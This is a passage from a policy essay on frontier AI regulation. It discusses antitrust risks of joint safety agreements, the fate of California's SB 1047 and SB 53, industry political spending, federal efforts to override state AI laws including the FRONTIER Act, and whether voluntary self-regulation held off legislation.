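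A company may still slow down alone, publish the conditions under which it would pause, or help develop common tests. Courts usually judge joint standards by weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. The legal risk increases when rivals agree on how fast to train or which models to withhold, yet such agreements would do the most to close the firm-industry gap.

Antitrust officials have good reason to be suspicious of cooperation between competitors. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler over technology that cleans diesel exhaust. The companies could clean exhaust better than the law required, but agreed not to compete by doing so. The agreement grew out of technical meetings, the sort of setting where AI developers would discuss safety standards. It may have benefited all three companies while harming the people who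 breathed the exhaust.

A law that set a common rule would remove most of this problem, because companies would be following the law and would not need a private agreement. Legislators could also exempt particular agreements after a public official had reviewed them. But a blanket exemption for anything companies called safety would also protect deals like the carmakers'.

### What the companies asked legislators for

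In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. Anthropic asked for changes and then cautiously supported the amended bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53 followed a year later with lighter duties, and Anthropic endorsed it. The legislature found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so Anthropic gave up little by supporting the bill.

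People in the industry have also spent heavily on elections. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political committee that started with over $100 million and wants one national standard instead of separate state laws. One of its early targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Leading the Future's initial funding is a hundred times the maximum penalty for a violation of SB 53, which suggests that the donors are more concerned about future laws than present ones.

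#### Attempts to override the states

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December Trump signed an executive order telling the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also withheld some broadband funding from states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state AI laws. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to do this.

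The White House has also intervened directly in bills. Utah's HB 286, written by Republican Doug Fiefia, would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and it passed a House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to a Utah Senate leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

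Matt Schruers, who runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, argues that differing state laws burden companies that operate nationally, especially small ones. CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. The complaint about conflicting rules is reasonable, but it applies less to frontier developers, because New York largely copied California's law and the few companies affected can afford lawyers.

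#### Federal bills in December 2026

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a broad draft that would have suspended state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July they introduced a narrower bill drawn from it, the FRONTIER Act, which proposes audits and transparency reports for frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). The bill would also bar states from imposing new risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on developers.

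Democrats then won both houses of Congress in November. Trahan is rewriting the bill so that it overrides only state laws weaker than the bill itself, an approach called floor preemption. The new version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

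The current bill lapses when this Congress ends in early January, so Trahan would have to introduce it again. Her party will have 56 senators, four short of the 60 normally needed to end debate, and Trump could veto the bill if it passed. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Fiefia, Schruers and EPIC's director, Alan Butler, all doubted at a panel on 1 December that a comprehensive law would pass within a year.

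### Whether self-regulation held off the law

In the regulatory-threat models, companies restrain themselves just enough to make a law seem unnecessary. Some of this record fits that pattern, including the White House Accord, which gave Trump something to praise in place of legislation and came while states and Congress were investigating the July break-in.

California fits this pattern less well. Its legislature modeled SB 53 on the voluntary frameworks and complained that some developers' reporting was inconsistent and insufficient. The companies had published frameworks for two years, so they could hardly call a requirement to publish them unworkable. Self-regulation seems to have made this law easier to pass, though it may also have kept the law's demands close to what the companies were already doing.

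The models do not cover campaigns to override state laws, which aim to reduce the threat of regulation itself. If these campaigns succeeded and no strong federal law replaced the state laws, companies could do less voluntarily and still avoid regulation. However, many of the campaigners are trade groups, investors and officials, who may not share the aims of every developer.

In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. It may have wanted a rule that would also bind its rivals, which would help with the firm-industry gap. Or it may have expected regulation anyway after the Hugging Face break-in, and preferred one federal law it could influence to a series of state laws it could not. Both may be true. OpenAI's response to Trahan's rewritten bill would help distinguish these motives, because the bill would bind its American rivals while leaving California and New York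 free to demand more. A company mainly worried about careless competitors should be willing to accept that, even with the extra paperwork.
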